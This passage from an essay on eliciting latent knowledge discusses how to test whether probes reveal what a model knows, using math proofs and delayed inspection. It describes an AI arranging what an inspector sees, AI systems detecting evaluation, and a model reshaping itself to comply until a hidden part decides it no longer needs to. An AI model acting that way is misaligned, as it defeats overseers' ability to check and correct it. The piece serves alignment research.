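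But a mathematician or a computer program can check each step of a proof without knowing how the AI found it. If an AI reports that the diamond is safe, there is usually no comparable document to inspect. *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes a related distinction within alignment research. It is most optimistic about automating work that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and treats the rest, which it calls conceptual, as harder. Judging whether a failure story is plausible seems to be conceptual work. Christiano and colleagues had given this difficulty as a reason to do theory early, since people who have already worked on a problem are better placed to hand it over to AI.

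Mathematics could still provide a new kind of test. Experimenters could train a probe on statements that mathematicians settled long ago, apply it to open ones, and wait for proofs to show which of its answers were right. Unlike experiments with quirky models, this test would include questions that no expert could answer at the time. But experts often guess correctly about open problems. If they guessed right on 90 statements out of 100, only the other 10 could distinguish a probe that reads the model's knowledge from one that reads the experts' guesses. The model might also not know the answer until it had found the proof. And because mathematicians and models share the same definitions, the test would not address ontology mismatch.

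Many facts about the physical world can also be checked later. The vault's owner could open the door and look, and experimenters could use such delayed inspections to grade a reporter. In ARC's hardest cases, looking doesn't help, because either the AI has arranged what the inspector will see or the harm is irreversible by then. More capable models make such cases easier to produce but no easier to label. Such models may also spoil existing tests, since Christiano says that AI systems can already tell when people are evaluating them.

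A commenter on Burns's interview suggested that the period when experiments on lying are useful could be short, or might not exist. A model that can't reason about what its overseers believe can't lie to them on purpose, so it has no internal sign of lying to find. A model that can might also be able to change itself so that it sincerely follows its overseers' wishes until a hidden part of it detects that it no longer needs to. The commenter granted that near-term systems might not be capable of such precise changes. If they aren't, the models most worth testing are those that already conceal things but can't yet reshape themselves. In 2021, ARC feared there would be little time to test them.
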